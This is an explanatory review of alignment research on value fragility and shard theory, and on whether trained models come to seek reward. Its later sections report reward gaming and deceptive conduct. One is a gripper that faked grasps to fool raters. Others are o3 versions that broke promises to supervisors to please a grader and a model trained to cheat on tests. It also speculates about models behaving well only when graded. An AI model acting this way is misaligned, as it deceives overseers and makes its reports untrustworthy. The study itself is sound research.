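In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If a powerful AI had nearly all human values but lacked, say, an aversion to boredom, it might fill the future with repetitions of a single experience.

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two questions. One is whether two people with slightly different psychologies would end up with the same values after enough thought. The other is whether a future shaped around one set of values would be nearly worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. Carlsmith suspects that this danger depends on extreme optimisation, because moderate efforts to satisfy similar values tend to produce similar actions. Turner asks about an earlier step, where a small change in design might produce a large change in values.

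*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a slight error in the reward is disastrous. The agent's world has a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward *M*. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε at each step. From the intermediate state, it can stay put or move to the goal, which sends it back to the common state. When *M* is 20 and ε is 1/15, a round trip takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step.

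The error is to confuse a state's reward with its value, meaning the future reward it leads to. The intermediate state has a poor reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. Suppose the agent maximises a blend of 87% reward and 13% value. With the common state set to zero, the intermediate state scores about 1.31 instead of −1. On this blended scale, staying there forever scores higher than making the round trip, which averages about 1.24. But staying there earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

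Compared with a baseline of staying in the common state, the designers lose about 190% of what they could have gained. The agent would lose only about 5% by its own standard if it followed the designers' preferred policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the same failure once *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

This confusion could easily arise when an AI learns rewards from people's choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps by where they lead, a standard learning method recovers value instead of reward. They prove the severe failure only for their three-state world, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the states leading to them are easy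 to stay in. The proof also assumes that an agent maximises the reward function it receives, an assumption that fits AIXI better than people.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask when an agent could pass a test of its values and still be catastrophic, meaning that ever stronger optimisation pushes human value to its minimum. One example is a railway junction whose two switches give four settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1, so it will choose the crash even though it is right about three quarters of the settings. If people rate no setting as perfect, only a test that allows no disagreement can rule out such an agent.

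The result is worse in a continuous world, where people's ratings vary smoothly from state to state. Some catastrophic agent passes however small the permitted rate of disagreement, because its ratings can match people's almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst state.

Even an agent that cares about everything people care about can trade those things off badly. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The agent must take any opportunity to improve one without harming the other, but many different outcomes meet that condition.

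These results depend on what counts as a small difference. If the agent's rating of every state is within δ of people's rating, its favourite state can be at most 2δ worse for them than their own favourite, because it can overrate its choice by at most δ and underrate theirs by at most δ. The railway agent is badly wrong about one state, so it fails this stricter test. But nobody can check every state, since even ten switches have 1,024 settings.

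Weaker optimisation would also reduce the danger. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from their best options instead of always taking the top one. A maximiser that wrongly gave the highest rating to one disastrous setting out of 1,024 would choose it every time, but a quantilizer with the same ratings that drew evenly from its top 10% would choose it about once in a hundred tries. However, *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep this restraint when it improves itself or builds a successor.

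Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic agents can pass these tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. They consider the assumption that training favours simple value functions, but the probability of catastrophe could then be almost anything, depending on which universal Turing machine is used to define simplicity. Answering Turner's question requires an estimate of that probability for real training processes, because a process that almost never produces such agents could be safe even though they are possible.

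## How shard theory explains the human properties, and whether this carries over to AI

Turner argued in 2022 that evolution almost certainly could not have built a circuit that detects thoughts about friends and rewards them, even though such a circuit would be the simplest explanation for why people care about their friends.

### Why genes can't point at a concept

Turner's argument starts with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. After training, the AI will probably have a concept of a tree, and in principle a program could count the trees in its model of the world. But if the engineer has to write that program before training, nobody can say which parts of the network will hold the concept, or in what form. Turner calls this problem information inaccessibility.

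Turner thinks the cortex probably starts out more or less randomly wired and learns its concepts from experience. If so, the genome faces the same problem. Genes can build a crude detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places, but they can't build a circuit that fires at the thought of death, family or wireheading. They also can't supply a routine that notices an ontological shift and adjusts a person's goals to fit.

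Turner uses the example of people born blind to argue against the idea that an evolved circuit makes us care about others by looking for the concept of a person in a fixed place in the brain. Such a circuit could work if concepts formed in roughly the same place in everyone, with edges in the early visual cortex, then shapes, then people somewhere further along. But the brains of people born blind divide up the work very differently, so the circuit would look in the wrong place. If it were an important cause of caring about others, people born blind would care less about others, and they don't. This counts only against detectors that look in a fixed place, and Turner accepts that evolution might have found another kind.

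Turner at first gave that possibility less than 4%. He raised the estimate to 8% because of a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, though the claim was now that genes have access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of chicks innate, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research tracing it to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

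In October 2024 the estimate rose to 30% because of a new training method called gradient routing. In ordinary training, an error can change any part of the network that contributed to it. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes depending on the example, so that examples about viruses, for instance, alter only one chosen region. Much of what the network learns about viruses then ends up in that region, so the designers know where to look without decoding the whole network. If a crude signal such as the face detector could direct learning in the cortex like this, genes could encode roughly where the concept of a person will form. Turner says it isn't clear that they can or do.

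That is a large revision to a premise that much of the theory depends on, although Turner still thinks the premise is more likely true than false. Either answer might be useful for alignment. If some mechanism gives genes access to learned concepts, designers might be able to copy it, and if there is no such mechanism, people acquire their values without one.

### From a taste of juice to a goal

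Shard theory is an attempt to explain how that could happen. Turner and Pope assume that the brain learns most of its concepts from scratch, largely by predicting what it will sense next, and that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A shard is an influence on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and active only in some contexts.

Shard theory's main example is a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby's genes supply a crude reward for sugar on the tongue. When the baby happens to get some juice into its mouth, credit assignment strengthens the computations that had just led to this, such as reaching for a pouch in front of its face. At first this is only a reflex. But the baby is also learning to predict its surroundings, and it comes to represent juice as something that still exists when it is out of sight. Once that representation helps the baby get juice, further rewards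 strengthen decisions based on it, and the baby begins to seek juice in new situations, such as when the pouch is in another room. When the child starts to plan, the computations that steer it toward juice, called the juice shard, "bid" for plans that the child's world model predicts will end with juice. Other shards bid too, and the child's plan has to settle the conflicts between them.

A commenter noticed that shard theory resembles how the brain of the lamprey, a primitive fish, works. Regions of the lamprey's brain each specialise in one behaviour, such as fleeing or building a nest, and send competing bids to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest one control the muscles. This is some support for the idea of bidding, but it is not evidence for shard theory's more distinctive claim that experience creates the bidders.

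Some research on language models has also taken up Turner's general picture. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing these models by the computations that influence their actions in particular contexts. Betley quotes a definition that uses Turner's example of an AI that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view.

The theory best explains the first of Turner's properties, valuing latent objects. The child comes to want juice because the concept of juice was guiding its decisions when the reward came, and the child needs no concept of reward for this to happen. The same account covers wireheading. Someone who hears about an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre judges it with the shards they already have, which favour friends and juice. Someone who has already pressed the button many times has a shard for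 pressing it. So the theory fits both the people who refuse Nozick's experience machine and the rats that forgot to eat.

Shard theory only partly explains how values survive ontological shifts. In a story Turner published in October 2022 about training an AI to make diamonds, the AI's concept of diamond survives later learning because decisions based on it keep leading to reward. Training therefore keeps strengthening those decisions, and a stranger concept is unlikely to replace the old one, which Turner describes as having "job security". LDAIXI has no credit assignment, so it lacks this protection.

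However, this protects a concept only while it remains useful for getting reward. It fits a child who learns that animals are made of cells and still has to deal with the same dog, but it explains much less about a believer who loses faith in a god. Turner lists a similar worry about the AI in the story, which might think of itself as a robot with a body and then discover that it is running on computers scattered across a server farm. If it valued being near diamonds, it is unclear whether that value would still activate and what "near" would now mean.

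Shard theory also partly explains how people reason about themselves. Learning to predict the world includes learning about one's own habits. For example, to predict what the kitchen will look like tomorrow, people have to predict whether they will wash up tonight. This learning could produce Turner's rule about anger or cocaine, but it doesn't explain how people avoid the logical trap that leads a proof-based agent to take five dollars instead of ten.

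Shard theory gives no estimate of pairwise misalignment. It suggests that a learner's values depend on which rewards it receives, their order, and what it already understands when it receives them, but it doesn't predict how far apart two learners' values will end up if one of these factors differs slightly between them.

### If values come from learning, why are they heritable?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory neglects behaviour genetics. Twin studies find that genes account for a substantial part of the differences in people's political, religious and moral attitudes. Miller took this as evidence that genes shape values much more directly than Turner and Pope allow.

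Turner answered this kind of objection with the example of mathematical ability. It seems to be heritable as well, but our ancestors were under little evolutionary pressure to do mathematics, so genes probably don't encode a circuit for it. They might instead change how fast certain regions of the brain learn, or how the cells in those regions are first connected. Genes could influence political attitudes in a similar way, without encoding the idea of a political party.

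This reply seems right, because heritability measures how much genetic differences contribute to differences between people and does not measure the mechanism. But if small differences in the settings of a learning process produce people with different values, then the settings matter. The designers of an AI would have to choose them without evolution to set them, so copying the human pattern of rewards would not be enough.

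### Reflection and power

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted for the sake of argument that training could give an AI a diamond shard, and asked what would happen when the AI began to think about its own values. By then it would have many other shards, some concerned with glittering things and some with thinking efficiently, and the outcome would depend on how it settled conflicts between them. Soares gave the example of a person who could never kill a hundred thousand people one by one but might still be able to drop a bomb on them. On reflection, that person could decide to care more about distant strangers or to put less trust in the reluctance to kill at close range, and we can't predict which from the strength of each feeling beforehand.

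Turner replies that a diamond *maximiser* is extremely hard to get and that the story was never meant to produce one. An AI that made a great many diamonds while also pursuing other things would count as a success. This lowers the bar considerably, since the diamond shard needs only to keep some influence. But Soares asked what reflection does to shards, and that question applies whether a shard has partial influence or full control. It is also more serious for human welfare than for diamonds. An AI that spends half its resources on diamonds still makes a lot of them, but one that cares moderately about people might use its remaining resources in ways that harm them.

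Tailcalled doubted that the human evidence extends to powerful agents. He argued that people live among others of similar strength, who can punish them and whom they can't reliably fool, and that they treat weaker beings, such as farm animals, much worse. Turner replied that power matters only through the reinforcement it causes. If a friend's approval makes a person kinder by strengthening certain computations, designers could try to supply the same kind of reinforcement without being the AI's equals.

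Tailcalled then compared shard theory to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of an AI's output serve as its reward. A robot gripper trained this way once learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Turner responded that if human values do come from a process like this, anyone who argues that the process can't produce decent values must explain why it sometimes does in people. Tailcalled had already suggested that it works in people because they can't reliably deceive each other, which a very capable AI might be able to do.

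Pope replied to the point about weaker beings that people vary, and that the best person out of 1,000 is only about 10 bits of selection away (ten halvings reduce 1,024 candidates to one). If some people would treat weaker beings well even with enormous power, the human process is already close to producing what designers want. But those 10 bits measure selection among humans, who all have human brains and nearly all grew up among other people. They don't measure the distance from an untrained network. Nobody can make this selection anyway, because we can't observe how 1,000 people would behave with that much power.

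People may be safe to rely on partly for reasons other than their values. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate to people, and that AI systems lack these constraints. An accountant, for example, may be honest as much because of audits as because of upbringing. This matters less for Turner's human examples, which were mostly private attachments such as caring about a dog, but it matters a great deal for anyone hoping to learn from humans how to build an agent they can trust with power.

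Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who restated shard theory as nine claims in December 2022, was more sympathetic to its description of agents than to its optimism about controlling them. He doubted that designers could reliably shape an AI's final values by choosing when to reward it, and he wanted the theory stated more formally. Another reader asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons ever move between shards. Without answers, it is hard to say what observation would prove the theory wrong. A later reviewer thought that most of shard theory's true claims had already appeared in work on predictive processing, and that the new ones, including the claim that values are inaccessible to the genome, were confused.

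### Do trained networks come to want reward?

Shard theory implies that a trained agent's goal need not be reward. In 2023 Turner and several colleagues looked for evidence of this in a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Turner's team found eleven channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network's movements by changing them. The network thus had two goals, the cheese and the corner, each active in some situations, and neither was reward. But it had no way to represent its own training, so it could hardly have had reward as a goal.

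Modern language models can represent it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They investigated whether the model aimed to do what its users and developers wanted or to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its output. Ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because both aims lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards what people want.

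So they changed the model's beliefs by training one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task but OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
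|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The swap is essential to the method because, in preliminary tests with only one set of preferences, models often inferred that if one authority liked something, the others would too. A model acting to please its users could therefore look as if it were acting to please the grader.

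Højmark and colleagues also tested models on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 tended to follow the grader's preference more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. A version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that was trained to cheat on its tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

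The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in so many ways that this result doesn't show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

*Physics of RL*, a post that works through a simple mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It compares reasoning about the grader with skills specific to one environment. Either can eventually earn full reward, and each improves with use. To take made-up numbers, suppose that practicing in one environment helps in every other environment 10% as much for reasoning about the grader, but only 1% as much for a local skill. With a single environment, neither has an advantage. With 100 environments, one round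 of practice in each improves grader reasoning as much as 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 rounds in a single environment would, compared with about 2 rounds for each local skill.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which traits training makes more common. The framework is meant to give researchers a shared way to test the so far mostly qualitative arguments about these changes.

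Even if varied training environments do favour reward-seeking, they also favour other things that generalise well. A commenter on the simpler model pointed out that arithmetic does, and trying to do what the user wants presumably does too. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage over trying to do what the user wants only where the grader makes mistakes, which suggests that accurate grading matters at least as much as the number of environments.

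These results count against a strong version of Turner's claim, that agents trained this way will not come to care about reward. They are consistent with the weaker version, that an agent *can* earn high reward without ever representing it, and Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for this point. The o3 results are also compatible with shard theory. If thinking about the grader often led to reward in coding tasks, credit assignment would strengthen that thinking and produce a grader shard that is active mainly in such tasks. But nobody used the theory to predict that o3 would acquire such a shard and Olmo 3 would not.

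The tests also don't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, perhaps to stop further training from changing its other goals. The second kind of model might value real things, as people do, and still behave well only while it thought someone was grading it.
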